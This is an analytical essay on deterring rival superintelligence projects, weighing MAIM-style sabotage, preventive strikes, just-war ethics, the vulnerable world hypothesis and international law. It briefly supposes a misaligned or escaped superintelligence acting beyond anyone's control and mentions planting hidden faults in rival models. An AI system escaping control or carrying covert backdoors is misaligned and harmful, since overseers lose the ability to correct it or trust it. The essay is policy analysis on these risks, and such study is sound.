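AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives several reasons to doubt that states can deter each other from building superintelligence. Satellites can find data centres but can't detect a better algorithm. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because its makers had needed much less equipment than American developers. A breakthrough could also come faster than spies can report it, and the work may be spread across many laboratories. Even successful spying causes trouble, because an agent who can check a rival's progress can usually steal its methods too.

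Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, leaving time to respond. They add that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM. But a policy of attacking suspicious projects makes mistakes more harmful, and simple arithmetic suggests they would be common.

Suppose 5% of the projects that worry a government are truly about to cross the line. Its intelligence agencies catch 80% of those, but wrongly flag 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 suspected projects, 50 are dangerous and the agencies flag 40 of them. They also flag 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Of the 135 alarms, 95 are false, or about 70%. (The figures are invented, and 1,000 is only a convenient number. With 20 projects, there would be one dangerous project and about two false alarms.)

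The next table shows how far better intelligence, or a different rule for raising the alarm, would help.

| Assumption | Alarms that are false | Dangerous projects missed |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 70% | 20% |
| Agencies wrongly flag only 1% of harmless projects | 19% | 20% |
| Two independent reports must agree | 23% | 36% |
| Either of two independent reports is enough | 79% | 4% |
| Half of suspected projects are truly dangerous | 11% | 20% |

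Requiring a second report before acting removes most false alarms but nearly doubles the share of dangerous projects that the agencies miss. A government that thinks a single miss would be fatal will want to act on either report alone, and about four in five of its alarms will then be false. Real reports are also seldom independent. Two agencies may rely on the same source or share a mistaken theory, as happened before the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

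A false alarm does little harm if the response is a telephone call or a request for an inspection, but a strike could start a war. Suppose 70% of alarms are false, each dangerous project has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a strike has a 50% chance of stopping the project. Striking in response to an alarm then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points. If the strike adds more than that to the chance of an equally bad war, it does more harm than good.

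Inspections would improve these odds, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to allow them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis that does not speak for the institute, calls this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it can't detect without the inspections it is demanding. It could get around this by demanding to inspect any very large data centre, since it can see the size from outside, but it would then be threatening facilities that are mostly harmless.

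### Whether the red lines are clear

AI systems would take over AI research a little more each year, so no single moment would be as easy to recognise as a nuclear attack. If AI did 60% of a company's research one year and 70% the next, a rival state would struggle to justify an attack over the difference. Critics call this "salami slicing", after the practice of taking something in slices too thin to fight over.

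Abecassis adds that developers can't easily improve useful abilities without improving dangerous ones too. A model that is better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. He also thinks a fully automated research project is about the last point at which anyone could react, so a red line there leaves little room for error.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no country has tested how destructive the attack would have to be. Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but it would probably send more jets if it were sure that no NATO country would shoot at them.

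These examples show that vague threats can deter, partly because the other side loses little by staying far from the line. No country needs to attack the American power grid. But AI developers earn money by making models better at programming and research, so ordinary competition would keep pushing them closer to a line around automated research. Frequent talks between governments could clarify the line, as Hendrycks and Khoja suggest, but it would have to move as the technology changed.

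Abecassis would prefer to draw the line much earlier, around the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can count chips, and a state that crossed the line would still be far from a superintelligence. The limits in the draft halt agreement follow the same reasoning. But a state that used force to uphold an early line would be responding to a more distant and less certain danger.

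### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis expects sabotage to delay projects without ending them. Developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to a saved version if someone interferes. Their hardware also varies and is spread over many sites, so an attack on part of it would give them time to protect the rest. In the tabletop exercises he describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but he had never seen even physical strikes stop development. He admits the sample is small.

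In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr repeats a related criticism he made with fellow RAND researchers Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. An attack on the electricity supply might also be less effective than hoped. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) mentions two recent events in which data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on backup power. The paper is about whether American authorities could shut down a rogue AI at home, but a foreign attacker would also have to contend with backup generators.

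Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the AI industry is vulnerable because the largest projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the hardware and its supply would take time and money that a developer could otherwise spend on research. They also argue that MAIM would be useful even if a rival refused to stop, because the rival would have to divert resources to defence and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid provoking an attack. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions.

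Sabotage can remove a project's lead without destroying the project. Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and an attack sets it back eight months. China is now two months ahead, so the United States has lost its chance of dominance and has a reason to retaliate. If each side keeps setting the other back by equal amounts, the gap stays the same while both take longer to reach superintelligence. An unchanged gap is useless to a government that fears being dominated, but the delay could be valuable to someone who fears misalignment, as long as researchers can use the extra time.

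Delaney notes that China could plant hidden faults in American models, or merely claim that it had, and the United States might then not trust its own AI for sensitive work. A developer who suspected such faults would also find it harder to tell whether its AI was aligned. Developers who expect sabotage will probably share less of their safety research, because openness would help an attacker.

MAIM could become more dangerous as computer security improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) prefers deterrence to a race, but warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could stop them only by threatening missile attacks. Under the plan, states would avoid this by leaving their projects somewhat exposed. Delaney notes that for MAIM to work, developers should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity. Weak security would also help rivals steal the models,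 which seems a serious drawback because a stolen model is harder to stop than one in a known building.

### Whether escalation would stay limited

A state that sabotaged a nuclear power's most valuable industry could not be sure how that power would respond. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American policy document under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If American leaders believed they did, the threat of sabotage would not deter them.

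The RAND critics worry more about what would happen if both sides did believe the threats. A state that reached superintelligence before being attacked might be able to block every later attack, so its rival would feel pressure to strike early. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Arnold describes how fear could spread because each government knows that the other may strike first if it expects an attack.

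Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* (2026), compares the AI race to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. He also borrows the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. Neither would start a fire on purpose, but each provocation makes an accident more likely. Even small risks add up. If each act of sabotage had a 3% chance of starting a war, ten acts would carry a risk of about 26%.

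Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from building superintelligence. They argue that a country with weak AI of its own, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost all hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. An orderly series of warnings would at least leave time to negotiate. They also reject the charge that sabotage is the aggressive act, because they see it as self-defence against the aggression of seeking total dominance.

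Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) are right that abandoning it would not remove the danger. Some of the measures they propose, such as inspections, talks between governments and remote data centres, would make a crisis less deadly whether or not anyone threatened sabotage. The threat itself is harder to defend, because governments that rely on it have to prepare attacks, and a rival that discovers those preparations can't know whether they are only for emergencies.

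Policy writers in Washington now openly discuss the most extreme options for stopping a rival's AI project. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that Jacob Stokes, a former Obama official, argues the United States should prepare in case China builds human-level AI first. He suggests cyberattacks or infiltration, which might not provoke large-scale retaliation, and lists missile strikes as the last and most dangerous option. TechRadar asks whether China would then be justified in bombing American data centres for the same reason. Under MAIM, it would be if the United States were the one bidding for dominance. The article also says that Iranian missiles have already hit Amazon data centres and put some American military systems out of action, but it gives no details.

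Delaney has roughly estimated the probability of each step in this chain of events, with the United States as the leader. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%, though it would be 51% if each estimate were 80%, and 12.5% if each were 50%. A 25% chance is too high for governments to ignore, but much too low to make this the default outcome, as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it.

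### What critics would do instead

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Each would also watch the other closely, keep up in AI research, and protect its society against AI-driven attacks. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, so that no single moment would give one country total power. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or to slow it.

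Both proposals would make war less likely if progress is gradual. They are less suited to recursive self-improvement that turns a small lead into a huge one, although Mazarr admits that governments might act rashly if they merely believed this was about to happen. They also conflict directly with MAIM, because Mazarr wants countries to disperse, hide and fortify their AI facilities, and MAIM requires them not to. If a misaligned superintelligence is the main danger, fortifying the data centres would protect the projects that someone might need to stop.

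### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Attacks on nuclear programmes are the best available evidence on preventive strikes, and their record is mixed.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq never rebuilt it, and still had no nuclear weapon when the 1991 Gulf War and later inspections ended its programme. But Iraq had responded to the raid with a larger, secret uranium enrichment programme, much of which foreign intelligence agencies missed. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making bomb material and the raid turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Others cite captured Iraqi records showing that Saddam Hussein already wanted a bomb in the late 1970s.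 Depending on who is right, the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years or brought it closer.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges that were enriching uranium at Natanz in Iran. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Abecassis cites an estimate that it affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Officials in the Obama administration reportedly estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics, including the researcher Ivanka Barzashka, point out that Iran soon replaced the broken machines and that its output of enriched uranium kept rising. Iran also built up its own hacking forces, and American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on banks in the United States.

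In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites and killed several of the programme's scientists. American aircraft then struck the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". The Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated in a leaked early assessment that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and suspended cooperation with Grossi's inspectors, who lost track of more than 400 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched most of the way to weapons grade.

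Agencies with access to secret intelligence could not agree whether the bombing had delayed the program by months or years. A government that sabotaged an AI project would probably know even less about what it had achieved. Both Iraq and Iran became harder to monitor after they were attacked. If the same happened with AI, an act of sabotage would make later false alarms more likely.

The United States has also twice decided against such an attack. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Some prominent people wanted to use that advantage, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. President Truman's government refused. NSC 68, a 1950 policy paper, rejected a surprise attack partly because many Americans would find it "repugnant"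 and partly because it might not force the Soviet Union to surrender.

Historians disagree about how much conscience had to do with the United States' decision not to attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s. The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Marc Trachtenberg has shown that American officials took the idea of preventive war more seriously, and for longer, than people had assumed. In the 1960s American officials also considered attacking China's nuclear programme. President Johnson's advisers decided against it in September 1964, and China tested a bomb a month later.

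Hendrycks and colleagues mention Russell's proposal and the plans against China as signs of how far states may go, but neither led to an attack. Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the countries that bombed them and had no nuclear weapons. The United States held back from attacking two great powers, the Soviet Union and China, even before they had nuclear weapons, and both have now had them for decades. This counts against the prediction that an American or Chinese bid for superintelligence would reliably provoke an attack.

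### Where the comparison with AI fails

Some differences between AI and nuclear weapons could make attacks easier, and others could make them harder. The largest data centres are easier to spot than a centrifuge hall under a mountain, and their owners depend on very few chip factories. But developers can copy a trained model in hours and store it anywhere, whereas Iran had to hide hundreds of kilograms of uranium. The AI industry also grows much faster than any nuclear programme has, so it could replace lost chips within months if the chip factories still worked.

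A centrifuge hall serves one government, but an AI data centre may serve banks, hospitals and customers in dozens of countries, including the attacker's own. Attacking a data centre would therefore harm more bystanders, and its owners would have commercial reasons to rebuild quickly.

Nuclear weapons and misaligned superintelligence differ most in what could happen after a rival builds them. The United States let the Soviet Union build a bomb, and the two countries then had decades to learn to live with each other's weapons, though they came close to disaster at least once, over Cuba in 1962. A misaligned superintelligence, unlike a nuclear weapon, might act without anyone deciding to use it, and fear of retaliation might not restrain it. The peaceful end of the American nuclear monopoly is therefore only weak evidence that the world could safely let a dangerous AI project finish. But a misaligned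 superintelligence would also threaten the country that built it, so a government that understood this would have its own reason to stop. A rival with convincing evidence of the danger might do better to share that evidence than to attack.

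## When harm to others could be morally justified

Consequentialists judge an action only by its results. On their view, a drastic protective action is right if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by enough to outweigh the harm it does. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if nobody acts, and r the share of that chance the action would remove. Let q be the chance that the action itself causes a comparable catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, that would not otherwise have happened. The total risk after acting is

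p(1 − r) + q

which is lower than p only if p × r is greater than q.

An action that removes a fifth of the danger lowers the risk by 2 percentage points if p is 10%, and by 10 points if p is 50%. It makes matters worse if it adds more risk than it removes. The table shows how such an action, if it adds 5 points of risk, looks to people with different estimates of p.

| Risk without action (p) | Most risk the action may add | Total risk after this action |
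|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 point | 9% |
| 10% | 2 points | 13% |
| 25% | 5 points | 25% |
| 50% | 10 points | 45% |
| 90% | 18 points | 77% |

This action would be a mistake if the chance of catastrophe is 10 to 20%, as Hinton estimates, but well worth the risk if catastrophe is the most likely outcome, as MIRI believes. The two sides could therefore disagree about the action even if they shared every moral principle.

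Estimates of r and q matter just as much. If the action removed only a twentieth of the danger, it would add at least as much risk as it removed, even if catastrophe were certain. A high p does not make an action more effective, so even certainty of disaster would not make every action better than none.

The inequality also assumes that the two catastrophes are equally bad. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, a nuclear war that killed a billion people would be an eighth as bad as extinction. With p at 10%, the inequality would then allow the action to carry a 16% chance of such a war. People who also count future generations can accept much more risk. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) cites Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth. Nobody knows whether a nuclear war would leave that future intact, but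 if it did, killing a billion people would be one ten-millionth as bad as extinction, and almost any gamble would look acceptable. Häggström now thinks future generations are an impractical detour in this debate, because AI may threaten people who are already alive.

### Enormous stakes and tiny probabilities

A one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction would save 8,000 lives on average. If only the expected number of lives saved mattered, killing 7,999 people to get that chance would be justified. Most people find this absurd, partly because nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance.

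Philosophers call such reasoning Pascalian, after Blaise Pascal's argument that an infinite reward makes it sensible to bet on God's existence. Häggström notes that even crossing a street has a tiny chance of starting a global catastrophe, just as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War in 1914. If the stakes are large enough, the same reasoning implies that no one should ever cross. He takes these calculations seriously but doesn't treat them as decisive.

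The objection is a weak reason to ignore the danger from AI, because several developers and researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more. It is much stronger against particular drastic acts. A small group planning sabotage may have a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe and perhaps a similar chance of causing one. If both chances are guesses, nobody can tell whether the plan helps.

### Limits that totals leave out

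Many people believe that some acts are wrong even when they produce the best overall outcome. In a standard example, a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient for his organs. The killing seems justified under simple consequentialism but is wrong under deontological theories, which hold that people have duties not to do certain things.

The most uncompromising deontologists allow no exceptions to moral prohibitions. Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", which in this case could mean accepting human extinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a more moderate position, threshold deontology, under which a prohibition holds until the consequences of obeying it become terrible enough. Beyond that point, consequences determine what is right. Threshold deontology might forbid torturing an innocent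 person to save two people but allow doing so to save a thousand. In one version the threshold is fixed, and in another it rises with the seriousness of the wrong.

Human extinction would exceed any plausible threshold for justifying harm. But critics ask why the threshold should be 1,000 lives and not 900, and nobody has a good answer. If the threshold is 1,000 expected lives saved, even a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction passes it, so the theory would rule out almost nothing. To work as a limit, it has to require good evidence that disaster is likely and that the act would help.

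Many deontologists also distinguish intended harm from harm that is only foreseen. If a government destroys an empty-looking data centre and a guard dies, his death does nothing to advance the plan. On this view, killing researchers to stop their work is much harder to justify, even if the same number of people die, because the plan depends on their deaths.

In *The conditions of liability to preventive attack*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan explains that people are liable to attack when they have lost the right not to be attacked through their own conduct. Using necessary and proportionate force against them does not wrong them. Everyone else keeps that right. Harming them may still be permissible to prevent a much greater evil, but it wrongs them, and they deserve compensation. The people saved must outnumber those killed, and by a wide margin if the killing is deliberate.

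### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer, an American political theorist, defends something like a threshold in war. His "supreme emergency" exemption lets a state deliberately attack civilians, which the rules of war normally forbid. According to *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, Walzer requires that the state be the victim of aggression, that it be about to lose, and that defeat be catastrophic, with extreme and widespread violations of human rights. The usual example is Britain's bombing of German cities in the early 1940s. Walzer hesitantly accepts the case for the bombing while a Nazi victory seemed close, but not for continuing the raids after that danger had passed.

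A misaligned superintelligence would certainly be a terrible enough danger, but it is hard to show that the danger is imminent before anyone has built one. The closest match is Vermeer's scenario of an escaped AI about to cause a catastrophe. Even then, the exemption covers only necessary attacks, and it is hard to call a worldwide nuclear electromagnetic pulse necessary when it would probably fail.

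Philosophers disagree about whether the supreme emergency exemption should exist. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, defends it as narrow and consistent with the value Walzer places on political communities. Primoratz, in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, notes that some just-war theorists treat the protection of civilians as absolute. *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”* considers whether a country's enemies could use the exemption too. This question is pressing for AI because China could regard permanent American dominance as the end of its political community. *The supreme emergency of war* (2014) argues that if such emergencies exist, states should go to war only in them. By that standard, even a strike that did not target civilians would require a supreme emergency.

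Walzer's idea of "dirty hands" is that a leader may sometimes have to do something wrong to prevent a disaster, and remains guilty of it. Such a leader owes the victims an explanation and compensation, and should accept judgment afterwards. A leader who thinks a good end makes the means innocent will see no need for any of this, so that belief is convenient for people who already want to act.

### The tests for going to war

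Just-war theory sets several conditions on a state's use of force, the first of which is a just cause. Self-defence against an attack is the clearest case, and prevention is much more doubtful. Walzer, in *Just and Unjust Wars*, rejects purely preventive war because it kills soldiers who may never have become a danger. But he allows a state to use force before an attack is imminent if it faces a "sufficient threat", which means a clear intention to injure, active preparations that make the intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk.

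Walzer's example is the Six Day War of 1967. Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled United Nations peacekeepers, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Egypt probably didn't mean to strike first, but considers Israel's first strike legitimate.

A project to build superintelligence could easily meet two of Walzer's conditions, because its owner would be making active preparations and waiting might be fatal. But the owner would usually not intend to injure anyone, since a misaligned AI would be an accident. Walzer wrote his test for enemies, and it does not fit a reckless inventor well. He also says that an arms build-up can count as a threat if it breaks an agreed limit. A government that publicly agreed to limit large training runs and then secretly exceeded the limit would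 therefore be a more legitimate target than one that never agreed to a limit.

McMahan is more open to prevention. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, he points out that all defence is preventive, because nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. He imagines a patient who will soon be completely but temporarily paralysed. An enemy has made detailed plans to kill the patient during that time, the police don't believe the patient, and there is no other hospital. Killing the enemy in advance seems justified. On this argument, imminence matters mostly because it is good evidence that an attack will happen. With a distant threat, the attack may never come, there is more time for other solutions, and the people who would be killed may not yet have done anything wrong.

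A right to preventive war would also be available to everyone. McMahan observes that the American government justified invading Iraq in 2003 by pointing to weapons of mass destruction, past aggression and threatening language, and that all three also applied to the United States. Similarly, if states could attack any AI project that its own leaders gave a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, any country could attack Anthropic's data centres, because Amodei's published estimate is 10 to 25%.

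Necessity requires that no less harmful method would work. If seizing chips or cutting the power would stop a project, bombing it fails this test. Bombing a project that was never dangerous also fails, and in the earlier example about 70% of the alarms were false.

War must also be a last resort, though a state needn't try every alternative if trying would leave it defenceless. Walzer sets no fixed period for diplomacy, and Israel spent about three weeks on it. In an AI crisis, one alternative is for the leading country to reassure its rivals. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States might reduce the risk of preventive war by making other countries more confident that it would not use powerful AI to trample them. This would help ease fears of domination but would do nothing about misalignment.

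To have a reasonable prospect of success, an action must have a good chance of preventing the catastrophe, which is harder than destroying a building. Most one-off actions would gain only months, so they would need a plan for using that time. A strike would be safest against a country without nuclear weapons, but such a country is less likely to be building a superintelligence.

Proportionality compares the expected good with all the expected harm. Suppose a strike would kill 500 people and reduce the chance of extinction by 1 percentage point, saving 80 million lives on average. The 500 deaths hardly affect the comparison, but an 8% chance of starting a war that killed a billion people would cancel the benefit. If the lives saved had to outnumber the lives lost by ten to one, a 0.8% chance would rule out the strike. McMahan thinks preventive war that relies on necessity could be justified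 only by preventing harms of "near-apocalyptic" size. Extinction is such a harm, but it still has to be discounted by its probability, and a small risk of escalation can outweigh the remaining benefit.

### Whether builders are liable to be stopped

The best moral argument for drastic action is that it defends people against a danger that others are imposing on them. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump over an opening bridge, saving five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. No sensible passenger would agree, but the driver does ask for consent, whereas AI developers impose a risk on eight billion people and have asked very few of them.

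Lack of consent alone does not make them liable. Häggström concedes that giving every affected person a veto would make large engineering projects impossible. (Whether the public as a whole must agree is a separate, political question.) Almost everything people do imposes some risk on others, so liability must depend partly on the size of the risk and whether there is a good reason for it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction in return for the benefits of advanced AI, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström replies that if each new model carried a 2% risk, extinction would become more likely than survival after a few dozen releases (35, to be exact). *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues from the right to life that no research or defence goal could justify AI development that ended in extinction.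 That is surely true of the outcome, but it does not settle how small a risk of extinction would be acceptable.

McMahan argues that someone who seriously considers committing a murder, and so raises the victim's risk from almost nothing to 10%, should bear the burden of removing that risk, because the victim did nothing to create it. Some AI executives give similar odds of catastrophe for their whole industry, but they have no wish to hurt anyone, so they are more like a drunk driver than a murderer. Most people think it is right to take a drunk driver's keys by force, but killing the driver would need a much stronger justification.

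Developers usually reply that someone else would build the technology less carefully. If a developer's work does lower the total risk, it imposes no net risk on anybody, and the case for stopping it by force fails. If the developer is honestly mistaken about this, it deserves less blame, but the public still has a claim to protection from the mistake.

This dilemma is older than AI. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, American physicists calculated that the explosion was very unlikely to ignite the atmosphere, but their report called for further work. They went ahead with the test. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom asks what they would have done if the risk had been 1% and settling the question had taken ten more years. He thinks they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. In fact, the atmosphere could not have caught fire, so someone who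 sabotaged the real test to save the world would have been mistaken about the danger.

Liability is also limited to what is necessary and proportionate. A developer might be liable to lose its chips without anyone who works there being liable to be killed. McMahan notes that even people who regard punishment purely as protection can insist that only someone who has committed an offence may be punished. Clear rules would strengthen the case for stopping a developer, because one that knowingly broke a published limit would have less to complain about than one attacked without warning for doing something nobody had forbidden.

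### Employees, users and neighbours

An attack would rarely hit the people who deserve most of the blame. McMahan makes this point about preventive war, where political leaders plan the aggression but the soldiers who die may not know of the plan. An attack on a data centre would probably harm technicians and guards rather than the executives and ministers responsible.

Researchers who understand the danger and choose to work on the most powerful models bear some responsibility for it, while a cleaner bears practically none. McMahan's *Pacifism and Moral Theory* distinguishes two meanings of "innocent". In traditional just-war theory, people are innocent if they pose no threat, so a technician who unknowingly keeps a dangerous AI running might not be innocent. Others define people as innocent if they are not responsible for a wrong, which would make that technician innocent. The second view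 seems fairer, but an attacker can rarely find out what each person in a building knew.

Responsibility should not be divided equally among everyone involved, because control and knowledge matter more than an equal share of the harm. Suppose the industry creates a 10% risk of extinction, or 800 million expected deaths. An equal division would assign 160,000 deaths to each of the roughly 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, or 1.6 deaths to each of 500 million users. The second figure would seem to make every customer a killer, but one person who cancels a subscription changes almost nothing, has no control over what the company builds, and may never have heard of the danger.

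Requiring a lot of control and knowledge for liability would exempt most employees as well as users, but requiring very little would make users targets too. McMahan's critics have raised a similar problem about soldiers and civilians in ordinary wars. For AI, the sensible answer is to target equipment and decisions, since stopping a project seldom requires harming the people who work on it.

Neighbours of a data centre and hospital patients whose records are stored there are not liable. A strike may put them at more risk than it spares them, even though they too would die in a catastrophe. Suppose a strike reduces everyone's chance of dying from AI by 2 percentage points and kills 1,000 of the 10,000 people who live or work nearby. The average person in the world becomes much safer, but each person nearby faces a 10% chance of death in exchange for the same 2 points, and could reasonably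 refuse. Harming them would need the much harder justification of preventing a far greater evil, and the attacker would owe the survivors compensation.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The broadest argument for extraordinary prevention applies to technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, or beneficial, and some have been grey, or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. As an example, he asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

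Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, countries can't reliably solve problems that need worldwide cooperation, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output lasting over a decade.

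Bostrom argues that general protection would require much stronger policing and global governance. He describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. It would cost about $140 per person each year, which is less than 1% of the world's output. He expects that if cheap bombs had already destroyed a few cities, the public would support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Such a system would take years to build, so a government that waited for a clear danger before starting might be too late.

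As long as building a superintelligence requires an enormous data centre, global governance matters most, because the likely builders are states and large companies. If better algorithms eventually let a small group build one, policing would matter more. Bostrom writes that, as far as his hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically" be enough for one dominant superpower to impose a solution in a dire emergency. That is close to a pivotal act, though he does not say it would be right. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and gives no overall verdict on surveillance or world government.

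Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world as vulnerable as Bostrom suggests, and warns against relying too much on governance. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* adds that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development is not inevitable. The point about motives is a good reply to fears about easily made bombs but a weak one to fears about misaligned superintelligence, which well-meaning people could build by accident. The point about development is more useful. Bostrom thinks stopping all technological progress would be hopeless and disastrous, but he accepts limits on particularly dangerous research, and a halt to superintelligence would be such a limit.

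The remedy could also cause a permanent disaster. Bostrom concedes that intense surveillance could help tyrants, and that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no way to replace it. Suppose the hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true, and a worldwide system would prevent half of the resulting catastrophes. The system would reduce the risk by 10 percentage points, so it would be worth having only if it added less than a 10% chance of something equally bad, such as permanent tyranny. Monitoring large stocks of AI chips would protect against fewer dangers, but it would be far less useful to a future tyrant than cameras around everyone's neck.

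## What the law lets governments and companies do

International law almost certainly forbids a country from bombing another's AI project because of what the project might produce. Governments have much more legal power over developers on their own territory, while developers have almost no legal power over their rivals.

To see how the international rules apply, suppose that country B's largest developer is training a model that will be ready in six months. Scientists in country A think the model has a 20% chance of becoming a misaligned superintelligence. B has broken no treaty, and the model has harmed nobody.

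### Force in self-defence

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state. This is a problem for MAIM, because threatening to bomb B's data centre could break the rule even before any attack.

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a literal reading, A would have to wait until someone attacked it. Many governments and lawyers also accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, and the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* states the rule that way.

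The classic test of imminence comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. In 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the ship. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Country A fails this test because it has six months to negotiate or cut off B's supply of chips.

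Some lawyers prefer a looser test. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that governments should also consider how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. His principles concerned attacks by armed groups such as terrorists. In the AI case, the scale of the harm and the lack of a later chance would favour A, but a 20% probability would not.

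A more basic difficulty is that B isn't planning to attack anybody. Even the looser test covers only attacks, and a laboratory accident isn't one. A would have a stronger legal case if it feared that B would use an obedient superintelligence against it, but A would then need evidence of B's intentions.

The American government claimed a broader right in 2002, when it said it might act against emerging threats before they were fully formed. Few other countries agreed. Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor, which the Security Council unanimously condemned, is probably the closest precedent for a strike on an unfinished AI project.

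Governments sometimes use force even when the law forbids it. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that the American operation against Iran in 2026 was neither self-defence nor authorised by the Security Council. A government that expects human extinction may also break the law, though fewer allies may be willing to lend it bases or share intelligence.

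### Necessity and sabotage

A state can sometimes excuse a breach of international law by pleading necessity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rule in Article 25 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (reprinted by the Centre for International Law). The breach must be the state's only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". It must not seriously damage an essential interest of the other state or of the international community.

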